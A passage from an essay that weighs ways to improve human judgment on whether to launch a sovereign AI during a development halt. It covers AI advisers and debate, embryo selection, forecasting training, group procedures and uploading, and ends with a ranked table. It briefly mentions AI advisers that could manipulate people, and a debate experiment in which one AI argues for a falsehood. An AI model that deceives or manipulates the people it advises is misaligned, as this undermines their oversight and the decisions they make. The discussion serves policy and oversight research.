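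Ben Goldhaber, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks AI systems will become better strategists largely as a by-product of becoming more capable. He thinks trust will take deliberate work, because people need institutions that different countries accept and ways to test and audit the systems' reasoning. His view implies that improving auditing is more urgent than improving the advice itself. If AI advisers deserved trust and everyone knew it, he argues, they could warn all sides at once when a race really was dangerous.

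People can use an AI adviser without trusting it if they can check its claims. They can more easily check a claim that step 412 of a proof divides by zero than an assurance that a design is safe. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. Reading a story is far easier than judging a superintelligence, but the result suggests that opposing advisers can be useful even when one argues for a falsehood.

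Different committees would also need different advisers. If committees in ten governments all consulted the same model, one mistake in it could mislead all ten, even if their members were otherwise independent.

### What people can measure

Companies select embryos for IQ partly because IQ is easy to measure. Nucleus trained its score on data from about 500,000 people to predict results on a test that takes a few minutes. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect stand-in for problem-solving ability, but good enough for his purposes.

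There is no comparable test of wisdom. If interviewing and rating each person on the Berlin tasks took two hours, testing 500,000 people would take about 500 years of full-time work. Even then, parents would be selecting for wisdom under only one of several competing definitions. If they select for IQ instead, wisdom will rise only as far as it depends on IQ. Given the average correlation between IQ and scores on wisdom tests, a gain of 7 IQ points would predict an increase in wisdom of only about 0.05 standard deviations.

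Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enhancement is common enough, some enhanced people will have the other qualities by chance. Suppose judges need three independent traits, each at a level that one person in 20 reaches. Among 100,000 enhanced people, about 12 would have all three. But without an accepted test for these traits, society would have to find those 12 by watching what people did over many years, and might choose the most impressive talkers instead.

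AI developers have a similar problem. They can train a system on mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and on forecasting because the outcomes eventually become known. But nobody can score a system's advice about whether to start the first sovereign AI. So the abilities that can be measured, in embryos or machines, will probably improve faster than the judgment people most need.

### Comparison and ranking

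| Enhancement | What it would mainly improve | Evidence and size | When it could matter | What it might worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Problem-solving, a little | Claimed gain of 2.6 to 7 IQ points; disputed | 2050s | Unequal access, unintended traits |
| Stronger genetic methods | Problem-solving, perhaps discrimination | Calculated gain of 50 IQ points or more; untested | 2060s or later | Shared errors, overconfidence |
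| Uploading | Speed and number of workers | None in humans | Unknown, probably decades | Value drift, faster AI progress |
| Forecasting training and teams | Calibration and discrimination | 6–11% from an hour's training; about 23% from teams | Within a year | False confidence on unfamiliar questions |
| Moral enhancement | Motives | Small trials, failed replication | Unknown | Bias towards one's own group |
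| Procedures | Group accuracy, restraint | Good for averaging, moderate for criticism | Within a year | Deadlock |
| AI advisers and tools | Forecasts, search for flaws | 24–28% in one forecasting experiment | Now | Manipulation, shared errors |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different questions and comparison groups. This ranking also depends on the assumptions that waiting is worth about 0.9, that a halt will last at least ten years but may not last forty, and that today's best experts have at least some ability to tell safe designs from unsafe ones. Its criterion is how much each method would improve the decision, not how much it would help solve alignment.

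1. Procedures come first because they need no new science, protect against bad motives as well as bad judgment, and would still be necessary if every other method worked.
2. Training comes next, together with choosing judges by their record. The benefits are modest but well tested, and calibration is what keeps unsafe designs out.
3. AI tools could soon be more useful than training, but only for finding flaws that people can check. As advisers whose word people have to take, they belong near the bottom.
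4. Stronger genetic methods might eventually bring the largest gain in discrimination, but they are untested and would take decades. Embryo selection as companies now sell it would make almost no difference.
5. Moral enhancement addresses a serious danger, but nobody has a method that works.
6. Uploading comes last because it would probably add speed before judgment, and because partial success could end the halt it was meant to make use of.

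Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption about today's experts. If they are right that current researchers can hardly tell a sound alignment theory from an unsound one, procedures and training can do little more than stop people from launching anything. Stronger genetic methods would then rank first for anyone who hopes to start a sovereign AI one day, provided the halt lasted long enough. Children enhanced this way would need about 25 years to grow up, so people who take that possibility seriously would have to begin the biological research long before they knew whether they needed it.
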